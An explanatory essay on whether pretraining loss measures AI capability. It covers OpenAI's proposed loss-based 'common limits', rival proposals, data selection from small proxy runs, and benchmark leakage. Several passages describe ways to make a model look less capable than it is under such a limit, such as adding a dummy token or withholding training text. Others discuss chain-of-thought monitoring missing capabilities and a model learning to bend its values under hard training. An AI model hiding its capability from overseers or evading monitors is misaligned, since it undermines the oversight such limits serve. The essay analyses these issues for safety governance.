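Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A token to which a model assigns probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the better a model predicts a text, the less space the text takes to store. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and one of 0.76 corresponds to 1.10 bits.

A model can predict many tokens from spelling and grammar alone. Others depend on the result of a calculation, the next step in a proof or the cause of a bug, so once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by getting better at predicting these harder tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods of building AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. If he is right, loss should track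 the general factor closely.

The weakness of this argument is that loss is an average over all tokens, so a small change in loss can reflect a large change in ability or hardly any. Suppose one token in 200 requires reasoning, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%. The loss falls by only 0.011 nats. The model could get the same reduction by making every token about 1% more likely, for example through slightly better guesses about formatting.

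Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a stronger result for a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model can copy some string of zeros and ones with near certainty however long the string gets, then there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. For example, a model copying 999 zeros followed by a one might be nearly certain of a zero at every position. If it gives the final one a probability of 0.1%, it gets that digit wrong, but its log-perplexity on the whole string is only 0.007. Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small network trained to copy and, with more noise, in the language model Gemma 3 4B.

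Confidence can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer the same probability, $c$, and is right in a share $a$ of cases where there are two possible answers. Then

$$L=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.93. The second model would have to be right 87% of the time to match the first.

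These results prove that lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, but not that the two often diverge in large models. Veličković and colleagues compared versions of a small model from different points in training. When the test data differed from the training data, the less accurate version usually had the lower loss.

### Tokenizers and test text

Log-perplexity depends on how finely a model's tokenizer divides text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file add up to 200. If the tokenizer divides the file into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If another model predicts the file equally well but its tokenizer produces 320 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.63. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an uncorrected comparison would make Anthropic's models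 look better at prediction than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference.

OpenAI's measurements may have the same problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a far larger improvement than it appears.

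Changes in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it's no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore scored models trained on different datasets by benchmark results instead of loss. In their small training runs, better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods. If data matters as much at large scale, this problem affects nearly every comparison of loss between an old model and a new one.

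The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's figures because OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found some evidence against the objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. But results on individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI used only one dataset, taken from its own codebase.

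### OpenAI's measurements

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI links a model at about 0.76 to its breakthroughs in mathematics.

Progress was very uneven. GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. It also notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small.

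Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. At 0.693, a model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 50%, up from 37% for GPT-3.5.

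Pachocki chose loss partly because it measures capability however much of the development process is automated. His earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), suggests another reason. OpenAI monitors its reasoning models mainly by reading their reasoning text, or chain of thought. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Loss measures the base model alone, so it tracks the kind of capability that this monitoring can miss.

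### The break in early 2026

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one.

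The rate before the break, 0.022 a year, is a poor summary of those years. Over a little more than three years, it adds up to about 0.07, less than the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4, the losses hardly changed for years, except for GPT-4.5.

From 0.76, a model would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months at the faster rate but in roughly three years at the slower one, so the timing depends on whether the faster rate lasts.

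gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it was probably a one-time catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power that had been waiting for them. If so, the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide to the long run than 0.156.

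Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed nearly flat. A developer whose pretraining never stalled would have less to catch up on. But if both companies did speed up in 2026, OpenAI's troubles can't fully explain the speedup. AI assistance with research may be another cause. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects another burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, with help from AI.

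Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI could test the suggestion by measuring the same 13 models on several kinds of text and calculating loss per character instead of per token.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

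He compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Epoch AI's capability scale differ by 22 points. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores lower than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

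Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and capability is close to zero. This is weak evidence about loss in general, because Kaplan chose these examples to show where it fails. The result also follows partly from the definition of pretraining loss, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably started from nearly the same base model. Still, the examples show how much pretraining loss can leave out about a model's capability.

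Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well will be capable, but one that predicts less well may be just as capable after enough reinforcement learning. A safety limit requires an upper bound because it is meant to keep developers from building models above a certain level of capability.

### Why capability indices show no matching break

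If loss measures something close to general capability, a sudden fall in loss should produce a sudden rise in capability scores. METR found no such rise in 2026, either in the ECI or in its own index. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis that had less review than METR's reports. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes, and the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

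The timing of earlier changes supports this. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared, when developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time. nostalgebraist (2024) adds, in a later post to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations.

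METR's explanation still requires the coincidence that gains from using output tokens slowed down at about the time gains from pretraining sped up, and by just enough to keep the total steady. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but METR's note is not evidence that it did.

The size of the mismatch also makes it hard to convert loss into capability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 uses long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher on ECI with a loss 0.028 lower. If every fall of that size added 10 points, OpenAI's faster trend would have added more than 30 points between February and September 2026. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the end of that period, scored only 16 points higher than GPT-5, from August 2025. Either a given fall in loss now adds much less capability, or GPT-4.5's advantage came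 partly from something other than loss. In both cases, a curve fitted on older models would have greatly overestimated the newer ones.

A better test of METR's hypothesis would use tasks that leave little room for long reasoning or repeated attempts. If the hypothesis is right, progress on these tasks should have sped up in 2026. WeirdML comes close because it allows only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated with reasoning models on the ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML. That analysis dates from April 2026, which is too early to show whether progress on WeirdML sped up after the fall in loss.

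### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise without a fall in loss, and Ivanov has estimated how quickly this happens. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the log-perplexity of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

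$$\text{ECI}=a-b\,L+c\,t$$

where $t$ is the release date of the finished model in years. The value of $c$ is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well.

Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in ECI scores. With loss held fixed, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models of the same period improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same for each kind of text used to measure loss.

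The 90% is less impressive than it sounds because it measures how well the equation fits the 19 models used to estimate it, not how well it would predict new ones. Release date alone also often explains a large part of the variance in benchmark scores. The 52% is more useful. If it applied to all developers, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most, so over two years the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27.

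The real slowdown could be smaller. Under a cap, developers would shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which should speed up progress at a fixed loss. Closed models have also sometimes improved faster than 6.9 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher at nearly the same loss, a rate of 15 points a year. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o, and the gain between them was equivalent to 24 points a year. Both cases come from the period when developers were first scaling up reinforcement learning, and Kaplan selected them, so these rates are probably near the high end.

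There are also reasons to expect a larger slowdown. Reinforcement learning may bring smaller and smaller gains when the base model stays the same. Some of the open-weight models may have improved by training on the outputs of stronger models, and this source of progress would shrink if the cap applied to every developer. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap has changed what developers work on.

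### Loss as the basis for a limit

For research, loss has advantages over a benchmark because it is easy to measure, changes smoothly and remains informative when models get nearly every question right. Researchers who compare two versions of a training method on the same text with the same tokenizer avoid most comparability problems. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but this hardly matters when the aim is to improve the base model. Loss is harder to use for a limit on capability, which has to work across companies that use different data and tokenizers and have a reason to keep their measured capability low.

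Loss has an advantage over training computation as a basis for limits, because it reflects improvements in efficiency. METR's Ajeya Cotra called loss a natural metric to track and set limits on.

Kaplan gives three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The most important is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

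Another drawback is that developers can change the measured loss without changing the model's abilities much. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), they can do this through how they organize training or through the format of the evaluation. For instance, a developer could postpone part of its text training until after the official measurement. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

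A developer could also use a less obvious trick, adding a dummy token that never occurs in real text and making the model give it a probability of 10% at every step. All the other probabilities would shrink by a tenth, so the log-perplexity would rise by 0.105, and a model at 0.70 would appear to be at about 0.81. This increase is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Blocking the dummy token would restore the model's full ability. An auditor with access to the model would catch this easily, but might not notice that a developer had left out training text resembling the test set.

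In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing its useful ability. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives. He may be right about developers that follow the rules in good faith, but the limit matters most for developers that don't.

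Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would push developers toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki himself warns that a model with apparently good values can learn to bend them when developers train it hard enough to achieve very difficult goals. But the capability that comes from reasoning is largely visible in the chain of thought, unlike improvements in the base model. Whether the shift would be harmful therefore depends on whether training that distorts a model's values is a greater risk than abilities that monitors can't see. Neither company has published a measurement that would settle this.

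A limit might also just delay progress. Lorica notes that developers could spend the wait finding better training methods. Stein-Perlman makes the same point and adds that another country might steal those methods and end the pause. Once developers lifted the limit, they could apply all at once everything they had learned, much as OpenAI may have done in early 2026.

No one knows where the limit should be, either. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and the same models would have different losses on a different test set. A common limit would need either a shared, secret test set with results reported per character, or a separate threshold for each company. Each company currently measures loss on its own data,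 so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

According to Faisal, Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants to add three measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, such as the ECI, which would cover what loss misses; direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies, since outsiders can't otherwise check results on unreleased models. This would be much slower and more expensive than measuring loss, but the two could complement each other. Because loss gives a lower bound on capability, a model with an unusually low loss is worth examining closely, but a higher loss doesn't justify skipping the other tests.

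Other proposals restrict what developers do instead of how capable their models are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, with such delays as his second choice. In late November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, and the pause did not depend on any measure of capability.

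## Predicting large models from cheap tests on small ones

A developer has to choose the text for a large training run but can't afford to test every candidate dataset at full size. The usual shortcut is to train a small model on each candidate, then use the dataset that produced the best small model for the large run. Researchers can check this shortcut only by also training large models on the candidate datasets, including those that did worse in the small runs.

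### Choosing training data from small runs

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this for 25 datasets. It trained models of 14 sizes on each dataset, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and used three random seeds for each combination, making 1,050 models in total. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At any given size, only the data and the seed differ, so a difference between datasets that holds across seeds comes from the data. Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of data, because those models also differ in architecture, size and post-training. Data can matter a lot even with the same amount of computation. In *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025), two series of models trained this way on different mixtures of the same sources scored differently on several benchmarks.

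Magnusson and colleagues measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs in which the dataset that does better in small models also does better at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%. Tests on models with 150 million parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the large model's computation. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong.

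A more elaborate method is to train models of several small sizes on each dataset, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none beat ranking the datasets at a single small size with the same compute. This is surprising, since a ranking at one size can't show that one dataset will overtake another at larger sizes. Noise may be part of the reason. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy across repeated runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks, and fitted curves can magnify such errors.

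High decision accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose the small runs rank the worst dataset first and put the other 24 in the right order. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, so decision accuracy is 92%, but the developer trains on the worst dataset. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, studied this problem with the same models. Scores from the 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the largest models, yet this was compatible with choosing the worst dataset for every benchmark. That is a worst case and doesn't show how often this happens. A developer would learn more from the regret, which is how far the chosen dataset falls short of the best one.

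### Rankings that depend on the training settings

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that *DataDecide* uses the same settings for every dataset, whereas a developer would tune the large run's settings to the data it chose. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. When the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed, a slight increase in the learning rate changed which dataset looked better.

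A simple approximation explains how this can happen. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on held-out text by about

$$a\eta-b\eta^2$$

where $a$ measures how well the training text pushes the model in the direction that the held-out text requires, and $b$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose dataset A has $a=1.0$ and $b=0.8$, and dataset B has 0.9 and 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.092 and B by 0.085. At 0.5, A lowers it by 0.30 and B by 0.325.

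Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the larger models separately for each one. The rank correlation between small-model and large-model results was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones. Their proof that the method works covers only a much simpler kind of model. At such low rates, the result also depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the held-out text, so a developer who picked unsuitable held-out text would get a stable but misleading ranking.

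Their models also saw each text only once, and repetition can also change which choice is better as models grow. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model trained on 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-based dataset had a lower loss than one trained on 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats.

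### Skills that small models lack

Small runs can't rank datasets by a skill that none of the small models shows. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked models' accuracy during training on MATH500, a test set of competition mathematics problems. The larger models improved steadily, but the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and drifted downward.

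The way a skill is scored can make it seem to emerge suddenly at a certain model size. Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$, which is 0.004% when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.08% when $p$ is 0.7. Models at these two levels would probably both score zero on 500 questions. The probability of a correct answer rises to 12% when $p$ is 0.9 and 36% when $p$ is 0.95. Accuracy therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though $p$ has been improving all along. A graded score, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, shows the early progress. For example, the average loss per token on the correct answer falls from 0.51 to 0.36 as $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

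Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much graded scores help. They divided the gap between the best and worst models on a benchmark by the typical fluctuation of a model's score near the end of its training. Benchmarks with a higher ratio tended to have higher decision accuracy (correlation 0.79). The table compares the usual scoring with a graded score, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the decision accuracies are for predicting those models from ones with 150 million.

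| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, graded score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

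The improvement in mathematics is less useful than it looks, because Heineman and colleagues used the graded score for the large models too, whereas a developer wants to know which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly by predicting the large models' accuracy from the small models' graded scores. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on the two programming benchmarks but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks. In mathematics, it passed 80% only when they also used graded scores for the large models.

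In mathematics, small models may fail to predict the ranking of large ones because the large models' scores are too close together. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the 25 large models was only 1.2 times the typical fluctuation, and chance alone would give 25 equally good models a wider gap. If the ranking is mostly noise, no test of small models can predict it. Close scores may not be the whole explanation, because the same ratio was only 2.0 on MBPP, which was still predictable. Testing this explanation would require target models large enough to solve a fair share of the problems.

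Graded scores can also fall while performance on the ordinary test improves. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compared the probability of the correct answer with ordinary test scores at different points during the training of eight open models. The average correlation was 0.81 for GSM8K, but −0.19 for HumanEval and −0.58 for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. For example, a model that learns to answer in full sentences might give a bare name a lower probability even though it has become more likely to answer correctly. Multiple-choice versions, which compare the correct answer with wrong ones, had correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 on all the benchmarks.

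### rBridge

Koh and colleagues designed a graded score for reasoning, called rBridge. A frontier model first solves each benchmark problem and writes out its reasoning. The small model then reads this text, and the program records the probability it gives to every token without asking it to solve anything. The score for a token $t$ is

$$-w_t\,\ln p_{\text{small}}(t)$$

where $w_t$ is the frontier model's own confidence in that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the small model gives 10% both to a number in a calculation and to a line break. Each has a loss of 2.30. If the frontier model was sure of the number but not of the line break, the weights might be 1 and 0.2, and the line break would then contribute only 0.46. Writing the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark.

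In the first experiment, models with 3.7 to 98 million parameters ranked the 25 *DataDecide* datasets with a decision accuracy of 80.8%. Other scores needed 100 to 733 times as much computation to match rBridge's accuracy. But the targets were two fairly easy multiple-choice tests, of school science and common sense. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 because its scores were too noisy at this size, so the experiment doesn't show that tiny models can choose data for mathematical reasoning.

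The second experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 13 billion on six benchmarks. Curves fitted using the small model's own test scores had an average R² of 0.30 and an average error of 3.7 percentage points on held-out points. With rBridge, the average R² rose to 0.87 and the error fell to 1.4 points. Results for a model with 32 billion parameters were similar. Without rBridge's weights, R² was still 0.87 and the error was 1.5 points, so most of the gain comes from using the frontier model's reasoning.

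Every point in this experiment comes from the same dataset, at different stages of training. Both models improve as training continues, so almost any measure that rises steadily during training would fit well. The number of training tokens might have fit well too, but Koh and colleagues did not include it among the six alternatives they tested.

They also applied the fitted curves to a second dataset, with a target model of 7 billion parameters. This test is closer to the decision a developer faces. rBridge identified the better dataset on all five benchmarks, but two of these successes mean little. On MATH500 the large models solved 14 and 18 of the 500 problems, and on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, they scored 10.2% and 9.6%, about what guessing would give. The predicted score on the common-sense test was almost 10 points too high.

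### Token-level proxy metrics

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also have models read expert solutions, but they calculate ten statistics for each token instead of only the loss. These include whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely and how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They average each statistic in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight, which produces 80 proxy metrics from one reading.

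They first tested these predictors on 18 existing reasoning models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) and six difficult benchmarks. In each trial, they chose or fitted a predictor on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| One token-level statistic | 0.54 |
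| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

Loss on web text barely predicts how these models rank. They have gone through different kinds of post-training, which can change how a model predicts ordinary text without making it worse at reasoning. A single statistic can be a clear improvement, but none works everywhere. Even with hindsight, the best single statistic had an average correlation of only 0.62, compared with 0.88 for the best combination of three.

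The 0.81 is probably somewhat too high for new models. Each trial fitted the predictor on 60% of the models and then ranked all 18, so most of the ranked models had already been used for fitting. Patel and colleagues also leave out an obvious baseline, the average score on the four known benchmarks, which should rank models fairly well because benchmark scores correlate strongly across released models.

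To study data selection, they used the *DataDecide* models. Their best statistic, top-five accuracy with more weight on common tokens, had a decision accuracy above 85% using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's computation. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. However, they picked this statistic from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so a developer who had to pick one in advance should expect lower accuracy.

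Proxy metrics can also predict a model's accuracy at the end of a training run from data early in the run. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training and predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 from computation. However, the proxy metric gave the most accurate predictions on only five of the ten benchmarks, and the test covered only one model.

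### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Small runs usually end with pretraining, but the models people use are trained further. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, then fine-tuned them all on the same set of instructions and good answers. For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated the nine scores before fine-tuning with the nine scores after.

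| Measure | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Confidence | about 0.67 | about 0.4 |

Accuracy carried over slightly better in the larger models, but the difference is small enough to be chance, since every correlation is based on the same nine mixtures. Confidence, the average probability that a model gives to the answer it chooses, carried over much worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger models learn a separate level of confidence for each kind of task during fine-tuning.

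Small models' scores on science and common-sense tests best predicted large models' scores. Some language tests had negative correlations at 240 million parameters, such as −0.34 for MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With nine mixtures, the true correlation for MNLI could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4, so the result is a reason to distrust MNLI as an early test but not to reverse its ranking of the mixtures.

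The effect of the data also changed with model size. Using educational web pages instead of general ones raised accuracy on tests of this kind by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. A developer who relied on the smaller models would have chosen the worse data for these tests for a model only four times as large.

### The distance to frontier models

The best evidence on choosing data covers models only up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest *DataDecide* models are about that size and took 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, and Wang and colleagues' target models were no bigger. Koh and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but at that size they varied only the amount of training on one dataset, and at 7 billion they compared only two datasets. The open-weight models in Ivanov's study of pretraining loss have up to 1 trillion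 parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest *DataDecide* models.

Large developers can narrow this gap by using bigger proxies. Koh and colleagues report that some use models with up to 15 billion parameters to measure reasoning. Models of that size can solve many problems that the small models in these experiments can't, so their ordinary test scores are more informative. But nobody has published a set of frontier-sized models trained on many different datasets, because each would cost as much as a flagship model. Without such a set, outsiders can't tell how often the bigger proxies lead to the right choice of dataset.

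## What training for the proxy does to it

A developer that uses small training runs to choose data wants the proxy to be accurate and gains nothing by inflating its results. But a higher score on a published test attracts customers whether or not the model is better. Developers can raise such a score in four ways, sometimes without meaning to.

If test questions and their solutions leak into the training data, the model can recall an answer without working it out. Practice on the test's format uses similar questions, but not the test's own. It improves the model's ability to answer such questions, though perhaps little else. Training on the wider skill is broader. For a drawing test, a developer would train the model to draw many different things. A developer can also test a model many times, or on many benchmarks, and publish only the best results, which doesn't change the model.

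The table shows where a gain from each should appear. Real cases often mix several of them.

| How the score rose | New questions of the same kind | Related tasks | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Practice on the format | Gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Training on the wider skill | Gain | Gain | Little gain |
| Publishing the best results | No gain | No gain | No gain |

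Whether training a model on the wider skill makes a proxy less accurate depends on what the proxy is meant to predict. After a company teaches its model to draw, a drawing test still measures how well the model draws, but it overstates the model's general capability.

### Leaked answers

Testing models on new questions is the most direct way to check for leaks. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. They also checked that it was no harder than the original. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

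Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops (rank correlation about 0.6), so leaked problems probably explain part of the drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

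The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. A model that can solve 95% of the problems without memorized answers can gain at most five points from them.

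Some recent leaks are far more extensive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer when neither was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, including a spelling mistake in one, and 80% of GSM8K.

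The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every recited question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

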